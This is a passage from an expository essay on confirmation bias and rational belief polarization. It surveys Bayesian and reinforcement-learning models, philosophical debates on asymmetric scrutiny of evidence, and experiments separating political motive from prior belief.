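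This flexibility is also a weakness, because a modeller who can choose people's background beliefs after seeing the results can make many reactions look rational. Jern and colleagues respond that some patterns of belief change break Bayes' rule whatever the background beliefs. One example is a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whether the ball lands on red, black or green. To detect bias in this way, an experimenter has to find out how the same person would react to opposite results.

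Jern and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they supplied the background beliefs themselves. They told 417 people about a patient with one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes, and showed them how common each disease was. Participants said which class the patient's disease probably belonged to, saw two contradictory test results, and answered again. Contradictory results can raise confidence in the more probable class. For example, suppose the diseases in class L have probabilities of 5% and 30%, and those in class Y have probabilities of 40% and 25%. One test points to the 5% disease and the other to the 40% disease. If each test is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three diseases at random, the probability of class Y rises from 65% to 82%, because the test pointing to the rare disease is probably wrong.

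When tests like these should have made people more confident, and the researchers reminded them that both tests couldn't be right, 43% did become more confident, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests named only the two classes and so cancelled out. When the tests should have made people less confident, 63% did, compared with 39% of the control group. People responded to the background information, but many responded wrongly. Without the reminder, the most common reaction to tests that should have raised confidence was to become less confident. The experiment shows that some people can diverge for good reasons when they have no stake in the answer, but it can't show that this is why they diverge over politics.

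*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* concludes that ideally rational people can polarize even when they share an endless stream of evidence.

### Is it reasonable to look harder at unwelcome evidence?

People often spend more time looking for faults in studies that contradict their beliefs. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends the beliefs that can result. (He is not the Kelly who re-examined *When Prophecy Fails*.) He contrasts two ways to reject an argument. A dogmatist reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. Another person suspects a mistake for the same reason, but looks for one and finds it. The second person has a good reason to reject the argument, and that reason is no weaker even though prior disbelief prompted the search. Kelly adds that scientists work in much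 the same way, putting more effort into explaining anomalies than into questioning results that their theories predicted.

Kelly concedes that people who know they scrutinize one side more than the other should expect the faults they know about to be a biased sample, and should be less confident as a result. We can calculate how much difference this makes by returning to Gita, who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and reads one study on each side. Suppose again that half of all studies have a flaw that makes them worthless, while sound studies have a likelihood ratio of 3. Gita checks only the unwelcome study for flaws, and always finds one if it is there.

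- If she finds a flaw and takes the welcome study at face value, her odds go from 4 to 12, a probability of 92%.
- If she finds a flaw but remembers that the welcome study might have one too, she gives that study a likelihood ratio of only 1.67 and rises to 87%.
- If she finds no flaw, the unwelcome study is sound and she should fall to 69%.

Given what Gita knows before she starts looking, she has a 61% chance of finding a flaw. The average of 87% and 69%, weighted by their chances, is exactly 80%. She will probably become a bit more confident, but she risks a larger fall, so on average she gains nothing. If people like Gita reliably become more confident, they must be forgetting either that they didn't check the welcome study or that failing to find a flaw counts against their view.

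In *Evidentialism and belief polarization*, McWilliams (2021) argues that beliefs polarized in Kelly's way are not justified. As Westfall explains the objection in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*, an unnoticed flaw in the welcome study counts against the reader's belief if a little more thought would have revealed it and only a lack of motivation got in the way. Westfall replies that everyone overlooks some flaws, so hardly any belief based on evidence would meet this standard. Westfall prefers to require a minimum level of scrutiny for all evidence and allow extra scrutiny of unwelcome evidence. This is sensible advice for a reader with limited time, but the correction in Gita's example is still needed.

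Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, goes further than Kelly and argues that people can rationally polarize even when they know what they are doing. The argument concerns ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person unsure how confident they ought to be. For example, someone might have a few seconds to decide whether P_A_ET can be completed to make an English word. If they think of "planet", they know they should be certain, but if they find nothing, they can't tell whether there is no word or they are missing an obvious one.

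In Dorst's model, a coin toss decides whether there is a word, and a person who looks for it finds it half the time. The person's confidence should rise to 100% if they find the word. If there is no word, it should fall to one third. If there is a word that they miss, the letters still look faintly word-like, and their confidence should rise to two thirds. The average is

½ × ⅓ + ¼ × ⅔ + ¼ × 1 = 58%

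so a person who starts at 50% can expect a search to raise their confidence. Looking for flaws in a study has the same structure, according to Dorst. A flaw is clear evidence and the lack of one is ambiguous, so people who keep searching the other side's studies will drift towards their own side. Dorst also argues that they have a good reason to choose those studies, since people are better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with. Each search should make them more accurate, even though a long series of searches predictably makes them extreme. The long series works only if they forget the details of each search as they go.

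Dorst tested the first part of this with word puzzles. For one group of participants, a word existed only if a coin had landed heads, and for another, only if it had landed tails. Average confidence in heads ended at 58% in the first group and 36% in the second. The two groups diverged much less when they saw marbles drawn from urns, where it was clear what the evidence meant.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the ambiguity disappears once we specify exactly what the person observed. If they noticed that the letters looked word-like, that is an observation they can update on using Bayes' rule. If they noticed nothing, their confidence that there is a word should fall to one third whether or not there is one, and the average returns to 50%. Dorst answers that people can respond to a hint without being sure that they have seen one. Westfall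 objects that the asymmetry is in the wrong direction, because finding a flaw is clear evidence against a study. But if the study opposes one's own view, evidence against it favours that view, which is the direction Dorst needs.

Dorst and the LessWrong critic agree that people's beliefs may shift in predictable directions. The critic accepts that this may happen because people can't keep track of every possible observation, but calls it a failure of rationality. For anyone building an update rule, this agreement matters more than the philosophical disputes, because the equation would be the same whether or not the shift is rational.

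### Learning more from confirming results

Psychologists have also looked for confirmation bias in very simple decisions, using models of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. A person repeatedly chooses between two options, such as slot machines, and keeps an estimate Q of what each one pays. After a result R, the estimate changes by

new Q = old Q + α × (R − old Q)

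where the learning rate α sets how much the person learns from a surprise. An unbiased learner uses the same α for good and bad results. A learner with confirmation bias uses a larger α for results that support their latest choice, which are a win on the machine they chose and a loss on the one they didn't.

Suppose Omar expects 0.5 from each machine and chooses the left one. His learning rate is 0.3 for confirming results and 0.1 for disconfirming ones. A win on the left raises his estimate for that machine to 0.65, while a loss would lower it only to 0.45. If he stays with the left machine, and each machine wins once and then loses once, he ends up valuing the left at 0.585 and the right at 0.385, though their records are identical.

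Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, estimated learning rates in two experiments with 20 people each. In the first, people saw only the result of the option they chose, and they learned more from good results than from bad ones, which optimism could explain. In the second, people also saw what the other option would have paid, and for that option they learned more from bad results. Confirmation bias can explain this second pattern, but optimism can't. A model with one learning rate for confirming results and another for disconfirming ones also fitted better than a model with four separate rates, after a penalty for the extra parameters.

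A habit of repeating choices could produce the same pattern. Suppose Omar loses on the left machine, lowers his estimate by the proper amount, and chooses that machine again out of habit. Fitting a model without habits to his choices would give a small learning rate for losses, as if the loss had barely changed his estimate. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, confirmed this by simulating learners with equal learning rates and a strong habit. When they fitted the usual model to the simulated choices, it falsely indicated a confirmation bias.

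Palminteri and colleagues had tested whether a habit of repeating the most recent choice could explain their data, but it fitted less well than the bias did. Sugawara and Katahira allowed the habit to build up over several choices, then ran similar online tasks, each with 143 people. They found a large confirmation bias when their model left out the habit, but the bias was no longer statistically significant when they included it. They also reanalysed two earlier datasets in which researchers had reported unequal learning rates, and the difference remained in only one. *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task* also attributes to habit people's persistence with avatars that often reject them. Asking people what they expect each option to pay, as well as recording their choices, would help to separate the two explanations, because a habit should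 affect only the choices.

If the bias is real, it can have lasting effects. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* points out that experience should normally correct a false expectation about how much something will hurt. But if the expectation changes how much pain people feel, and they learn less from experiences that contradict it, the expectation may never go away.

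### Can a bias improve choices?

In 2022, Germain Lefebvre, Christopher Summerfield and Rafal Bogacz simulated learners with this kind of confirmation bias and found that they often earned *more* than unbiased ones, especially when their choices were erratic. We can see why by working out where the estimates settle. Suppose the left machine pays 1 on 60% of plays and the right machine pays 1 on 40%, and the learner sees both results. An estimate stops drifting when the average upward and downward changes cancel out. For a left machine that the learner always chooses, this happens when

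(confirming rate) × 0.6 × (1 − Q) = (disconfirming rate) × 0.4 × Q

If the confirming rate is three times the disconfirming one, Q settles at about 0.82. By the same reasoning, the value of the unchosen right-hand machine settles at about 0.18. The learner sees a gap of 0.64 when the real gap is 0.2, so an erratic learner is less likely to choose the worse machine.

The next table gives the long-run result for a learner who picks the left-hand machine with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−5 × gap)), including the effect of occasionally picking the right-hand machine.

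| Confirming rate ÷ disconfirming rate | Share of choices that go to the better machine |
|---|---|
| 1 (unbiased) | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99%, or 4% after a strong early preference for the worse machine |

A moderate bias helps the learner make better choices, but a strong one can keep the learner on the wrong machine, because a few early wins make it look so good that later losses hardly matter. Even a moderate bias makes the learner's estimates less accurate than an unbiased learner's, so they would mislead anyone who used them to decide how much a machine was worth. An unbiased learner could do equally well by choosing more consistently, so the bias is useful mainly to people who can't do that.

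*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* extends the idea to simulated groups whose members see each other's choices and rewards. A moderate bias again helped under a wide range of conditions. With a strong bias and plentiful rewards, groups could settle into a worse-performing state, and small groups sometimes polarized. This makes sense, since agents who favour an inferior option will keep seeing their preference confirmed if that option is usually rewarded.

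Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor reached a similar conclusion in "Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?" (2024). They simulated communities, such as groups of scientists, whose members test competing options and share results. An unbiased community risks agreeing too soon. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 60%. In a trial of ten patients, the new treatment has a 17% chance of curing four or fewer. If every doctor accepts that result and returns to the old treatment, nobody will collect the evidence that could correct the mistake. A doctor who already favoured the new treatment and doubts the result will keep using it, and will probably produce better results for the others to see.

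The benefit depends on the doubters eventually changing their minds. Gabriel and O'Connor found that a stronger form of the bias can harm the group, because people who refuse to learn from contrary results can stick with a bad option permanently. The benefit also requires that people can learn about an option only by trying it. In Rabin and Schrag's model, signals keep arriving whatever the teacher believes, so stubbornness produces no new information and the bias only does harm. Many political beliefs are closer to that case, because a voter's opinion of a tax has almost no effect on what economists find out about it.

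### Separating motive from prior belief

The strongest claim about confirmation bias is that people believe what they *want* to believe. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that the standard experiments can't establish this. Researchers typically give people a randomly chosen report whose conclusion either suits their political party or doesn't, then ask how good the report is. People rate the report more highly when it suits their party. But a conclusion that suits someone's party is usually also one they already thought likely, so the random assignment changes both whether they like the conclusion and whether it fits their prior beliefs. Paula would trust a source at 60% if it agreed with her and 34% if it didn't, even though she doesn't care what the answer is.

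One remedy is to measure prior beliefs and adjust for them. When Tappin, Pennycook and Rand did this in three later studies, political identity still affected how people reasoned. However, they found no evidence for the popular idea that this effect is stronger in people who are better at reasoning. The effect of prior factual beliefs did appear to be stronger in those people. If a single survey question captures a person's prior belief imperfectly, the adjustment will be incomplete, and some of the effect of that belief will look like the effect of a political motive.

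In "The Fake News Effect", the economist Michael Thaler found a way to make prior beliefs irrelevant. About 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime and immigration, each giving a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying either that the true answer was higher than their number or that it was lower. They had to judge whether the message came from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied.

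Suppose someone answers 100 and the message says the truth is higher. The person believes there is a 50% chance of that, so they should expect a truthful source to send this message half the time. A lying source would send it whenever the truth is lower, which is also half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should not change the person's trust in the source, however strong their political opinions. Yet participants thought messages favouring their own party were about nine percentage points more likely to be true.

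This is much better evidence of motivated reasoning than a difference in ratings, but it requires people to report their midpoints accurately. Suppose they report a number slightly too far from their party's side, so that they actually see a 54.5% chance that the truth lies in the direction their party would like. An unbiased person would then give 54.5% trust to a message pointing that way and 45.5% to the opposite one, which is the same nine-point difference. Only mistakes that consistently lean this way, not random ones, would produce this result. The experiment also measures trust in anonymous messages about numbers, which may not reflect how people react to a detailed argument or a familiar newspaper.

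Thaler's participants already had their motives, whereas Charness and Dave created one with payments. Since the extra money was assigned at random, differences in prior belief can't explain its effect on updating. But a small payment may not affect updating the way party loyalty does, and experimenters can't assign that loyalty at random.
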